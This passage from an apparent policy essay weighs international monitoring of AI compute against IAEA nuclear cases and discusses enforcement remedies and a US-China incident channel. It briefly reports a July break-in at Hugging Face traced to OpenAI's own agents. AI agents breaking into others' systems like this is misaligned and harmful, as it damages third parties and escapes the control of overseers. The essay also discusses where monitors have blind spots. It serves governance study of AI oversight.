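The reply is right about where to look first, but the warning time it describes depends on the weights staying with the developer. If someone steals or publishes them, others have the ability at once. The reply also fails in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a monitor of the largest runs would probably have had it on the register, but would have learned nothing about the attack. The monitor could have used the register to identify whose logs to read. *Beyond Training* similarly treats compute thresholds as a first screen. Few companies train models on that scale, so a monitor could realistically audit the internal use of all of them.

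## What happens after a monitor reports a breach?

A monitor that finds a breach has to pass the case to somebody who can act on it. That takes several steps, and at each one somebody can stop the case or slow it down. At the IAEA the path runs as follows:

| Step | Who takes it | Who can stop or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Inspectors notice that the evidence does not match the state's account | The state, by keeping them away from the evidence |
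| Request for an explanation | The secretariat asks the state | The state, by answering slowly or in part |
| Formal finding | The Board of Governors votes | Half of the governments voting |
| Referral | The Board reports the case to the UN Security Council | The Board itself, by putting off the report |
| Decision | The Security Council votes on sanctions or other measures | Any of its five permanent members |
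| Action | Governments carry out the measures | Any government that declines to take part |

The IAEA's Statute requires its Board of Governors to report a breach to the UN Security Council but sets no deadline, so the Board can find a state in breach and then wait months to report it. A compute monitor that published its own findings would remove the need for one vote, because no majority could withhold a finding. Governments would still have to refer the case, decide on a response and carry it out.

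A case can fail because the monitor did not learn enough, or because governments knew enough and did nothing useful. Better instruments and wider access help only with the first kind of failure. The nuclear cases of North Korea, Iraq and Iran involved both kinds, in different proportions.

### North Korea, 1992–2006

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but accepted full inspections only in 1992. It declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium on one occasion. The inspectors' samples did not match that account, and according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the inconsistencies pointed to undeclared plutonium. American intelligence had meanwhile found two camouflaged sites that looked like stores for nuclear waste. Measuring the waste would have shown more clearly how much plutonium North Korea had made.

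The Agency formally requested a special inspection of both sites on 9 February 1993. North Korea refused, calling them military installations, and on 12 March it gave the three months' notice the treaty requires for withdrawal. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and referred the case to the Security Council the same day. According to the IAEA, the Agency's Director General offered a week later to discuss ways of protecting any military secrets at the two sites, but North Korea did not respond.

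On 11 May the Security Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. Thirteen members voted in favour, and China and Pakistan abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, according to a record made at the time by WISE, an anti-nuclear information service.

Negotiations with the United States followed. Under an October 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, and IAEA inspectors monitored the frozen plants. The freeze held for eight years but collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. In January 2003 it announced its immediate withdrawal from the treaty, arguing that only one day remained of its earlier notice period. It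 tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006.

The inspectors who went to North Korea in 1992 did well to catch a false declaration within months of their first visit, though without access they could not tell how much plutonium was missing. They failed to detect the uranium enrichment work. But North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty openly in 2003, and the Security Council imposed no sanctions until after the country's first nuclear test in 2006. The 1993 finding of a breach was still useful, because it led to the talks that halted plutonium production for eight years.

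### Iraq, 2002–03

IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 to look for nuclear weapons work, while a separate UN commission looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had produced no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

His staff had also examined the main evidence to the contrary. American officials believed that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to build centrifuges, but the inspectors thought the tubes were more likely for rockets. Documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger turned out to be forgeries.

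Vice-President Dick Cheney replied that ElBaradei was wrong and that the Agency had missed Iraqi nuclear work before. The Agency had indeed missed such work in the 1980s. Its inspectors had much wider access in 2003, but the old mistake made their new finding easier to dismiss.

The head of the other commission, Hans Blix, was more guarded about chemical and biological weapons, and said that answering the remaining questions would take months. The United States and Britain would not wait that long. They failed to win the Security Council's approval for an attack, but invaded on 20 March, two days after the inspectors left. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

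The monitor's finding on the nuclear question was correct. Two governments went to war on their own intelligence, without the Security Council's authorisation. A monitor with no control over use cannot restrain an accuser or an operator.

### Iran, 2025–26

By June 2025 the IAEA had spent years asking Iran to explain traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared. On 12 June the Agency's Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to answer. The same day, Iran told the Agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The Agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

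The United States joined the attacks on 22 June and struck three nuclear sites. The Agency stopped its checks when the bombing began, and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. The Iranian news site Tabnak has published the text of an IAEA report describing what followed. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. In September, Iran and the Agency agreed in Cairo on inspection procedures, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, the day the Board adopted a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium.

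The Board did not refer Iran to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, when it passed a separate resolution by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China were among the three that voted against it. The Iranian daily Kayhan reported that they also objected to holding the Council's 27 October meeting on the matter, but lost the procedural vote, which they could not veto, by 11 to 2. They could still veto any new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, had told AFP that the referral was "an exercise in futility" (*IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026).

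The same procedure had worked better twenty years earlier. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), after the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt some of its nuclear work, then imposed sanctions when Iran did not comply. Russia and China voted for those sanctions. The Agency had the same powers in both years, but relations among the great powers had changed.

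By 19 November 2026 the Agency had gone almost a year and a half without access to Iran's bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the Agency's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Iran's ambassador to the Agency says the attacks have made safe access impossible. Four Western governments, citing the Director General, reply that no technical obstacle remains. Iran's president says his country would accept verification, but only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

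Before the attacks, the Agency had estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms, enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. It now believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site but cannot check. In its November report, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the Agency said it was "not able to conclude" that Iran had diverted none of its declared material. It lacked the evidence to rule out diversion and was not accusing Iran of it.

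Detection had therefore worked fairly well for the declared stockpile until June 2025, although the old traces remained unexplained. Governments disagreed about what to do, and two of them used force. As a result, inspectors lost track of the uranium that worried everyone most. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants, so it may have delayed a weapon, but outsiders now have much less information to judge how long the delay is.

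### Is a trusted finding enough?

Miles Brundage, who contributed to two of the studies on verifying the use of AI chips, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* during the attacks on Iran. He says that a monitor for AI would need access to the largest data centres and credibility with nearly every government. He argues that the IAEA largely had both access and credibility in Iran, and that hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions, but war still broke out. Brundage supports an "IAEA for AI", but concludes that it would not be enough to settle conflicts between states whose interests really differ.

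He adds that agreement on the facts usually breaks down over what he calls the "last mile". Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment but not establish whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb, and the American and Israeli governments reportedly disagreed about that. In AI, he expects a monitor could follow the ten largest data centres much more easily than the top thousand. It might also struggle to discover that a company had switched off a safety feature to speed up its automated research.

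Part of Brundage's answer is that most governments and companies do not want AI to escape human control or help terrorists make biological weapons. If a trusted auditor could confirm that everyone with a lot of compute was taking basic precautions, no one would have to abandon those precautions for fear that a rival already had. This would benefit operators who would rather comply as long as others do too, and it does not depend on punishing anyone.

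The nuclear cases add some support. The finding on North Korea helped start negotiations, and France, Germany and Russia cited the progress of inspections in Iraq when they opposed the invasion in 2003. The loss of inspections in Iran has shown their value, since even the governments that bombed its nuclear sites are pressing for the inspectors to return.

But in each of these examples, somebody with power was willing to use the information. If the governments that matter have already decided what to do, as the US and British governments had by March 2003, a correct finding may affect only the historical record. The reply therefore refutes the claim that monitoring without enforcement is pointless, but not Brundage's narrower claim that it is insufficient. It also assumes that the finding arrives before the decision is made.

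### Slower than a training run

Governments have usually had time to argue about how to respond to nuclear breaches. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb (its *breakout time*). A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes 30 days on about 9,750 H100 chips. The table shows how many such runs an operator could have finished, one after another, while the nuclear cases progressed.

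| Interval | Days | Complete 30-day runs |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993: request for a special inspection to the Board's finding | 51 | 1 |
| North Korea, 1993: the same request to the Security Council's call to comply | 91 | 3 |
| Iran, 2006: referral to the first Security Council sanctions | 322 | 10 |
| Iran, 2025–26: the Board's finding to referral | 454 | 15 |

The largest runs can last several months, which would narrow the gap, but even the quickest of these cases took more than seven weeks to produce a finding. Some dangerous changes may not need a long run. Brundage thinks it plausible, though not certain, that an important change to an AI system could take hours, minutes or even seconds.

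The comparison is a little unfair to governments, because a forbidden run can take a year or more to prepare. Somebody has to obtain thousands of chips, find a building and connect the power. If holding unregistered chips is itself a breach, the monitor can report it before training starts. The comparison is most worrying for a registered data centre, where the chips are lawful and the operator only has to start a different job.

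Governments can move quickly when a single authority is in charge. In June 2026 a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models within hours. No international body has comparable authority, so the proposed remedies are meant to settle some of the argument before a breach occurs.

### Agreeing on the response in advance

Governments can decide on a penalty while they are still on good terms. The best-known example is the "snapback" clause in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Any party to the deal could complain to the UN Security Council that another was seriously breaking it. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, but could not use a veto to stop them from returning.

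Britain, France and Germany invoked the snapback clause of the Iran nuclear deal in August 2025, and UN sanctions on Iran returned a month later. The IAEA stayed within its role as monitor, since it supplied facts and the three governments decided to complain.

The snapback clause in the Iran nuclear deal did not bind governments that rejected the result. Russia and China say that the resolution behind the deal expired on 18 October 2025 and that no sanctions survive it, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. In September 2026 they vetoed an American draft to extend the work of the experts monitoring the sanctions, with eleven members in favour and two abstaining (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). The veto could stop the experts' work because extending it required a vote, although reimposing the sanctions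 did not. An AI agreement with a similar clause should fund and authorise those who monitor a penalty for as long as the penalty lasts.

### Cutting off the supply of chips

Another remedy would be to suspend chip exports to a violator automatically. Researchers have already proposed enforcement through trade, and with an automatic rule, exporting governments would not have to argue over each case.

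If any adverse finding suspended chip exports, inspectors would in effect impose the penalty. Governments could instead list a few breaches that inspectors can establish by counting, such as 5,000 missing chips. Exports would stop 14 days after such a finding unless member states voted to continue them. Inspectors would report the count, and governments would remain responsible for the rule and any exceptions to it.

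A suspension would also work slowly. The violator could finish a 30-day run on the chips it already has, so the penalty would affect its next data centre. A suspension would have little effect on a state that is already cut off. The United States restricts sales of its best chips to China, and on 16 November 2026 it announced further limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad. A few days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the second-tier chips it could still buy under licence because it was trying to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, the threat of a cut-off will weaken further as Chinese production grows.

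### Pausing while others decide

Of the three remedies, only a pause could take effect before a training run ends. A suspected operator would stop the disputed job while governments considered the evidence. Little completed training would be lost, because developers regularly save a model's weights and can resume from the last copy. If chips rent for $2 an hour each, leaving 10,000 of them idle for two weeks would cost about $6.7 million. The operator would also lose time to its competitors, which could matter more than the money.

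A monitor that could order even a short pause would have the power to stop an operator, and repeated pauses could amount to a ban. Governments could instead give that power to a small standing panel. The monitor would send its evidence to the panel, which would have 48 hours to order a pause. The pause would end after 14 days unless the member states extended it. This limit prevents a deadlock among the member states from prolonging the pause, but it also means that a violator backed by one of them might only have to wait two weeks.

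None of these arrangements can make a determined state obey. North Korea could have ignored a pause as it ignored the Security Council. But everyone would know about a refusal within days, and governments could begin discussing stronger measures before the run finished.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China took a much smaller first step when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that such talks must not "drift toward global governance".

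The two governments would alert each other directly, without a monitor. Neither would admit inspectors, and nobody would check whether a warning was true or whether a government had withheld information. This makes the arrangement easier for governments to accept than any inspectorate.

The channel was not yet working when the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. VOA (2026), the American government's international broadcaster, reported shortly beforehand that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent had said they would use the talks to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and to share methods of testing advanced models.

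The meeting ended without an announcement that the channel had opened. In its account, China called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the governments had agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other about serious incidents, but it remained unclear what it would cover and how it would work. Bessent reported a different result the next day, saying both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. He didn't describe how this could be verified, and an outsider would find it hard to tell from an attack how much of the decision a person had made.

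A working channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, imagines AI agents accidentally getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He writes that it is unclear how one government would then assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

The July attack on Hugging Face suggests that the caller might know little. OpenAI did not trace the break-in to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face announced it. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing could have used the channel on the first day to ask what was happening. Washington would have had nothing reliable to say for those four days, and after that Beijing would have had to take OpenAI's account on trust.
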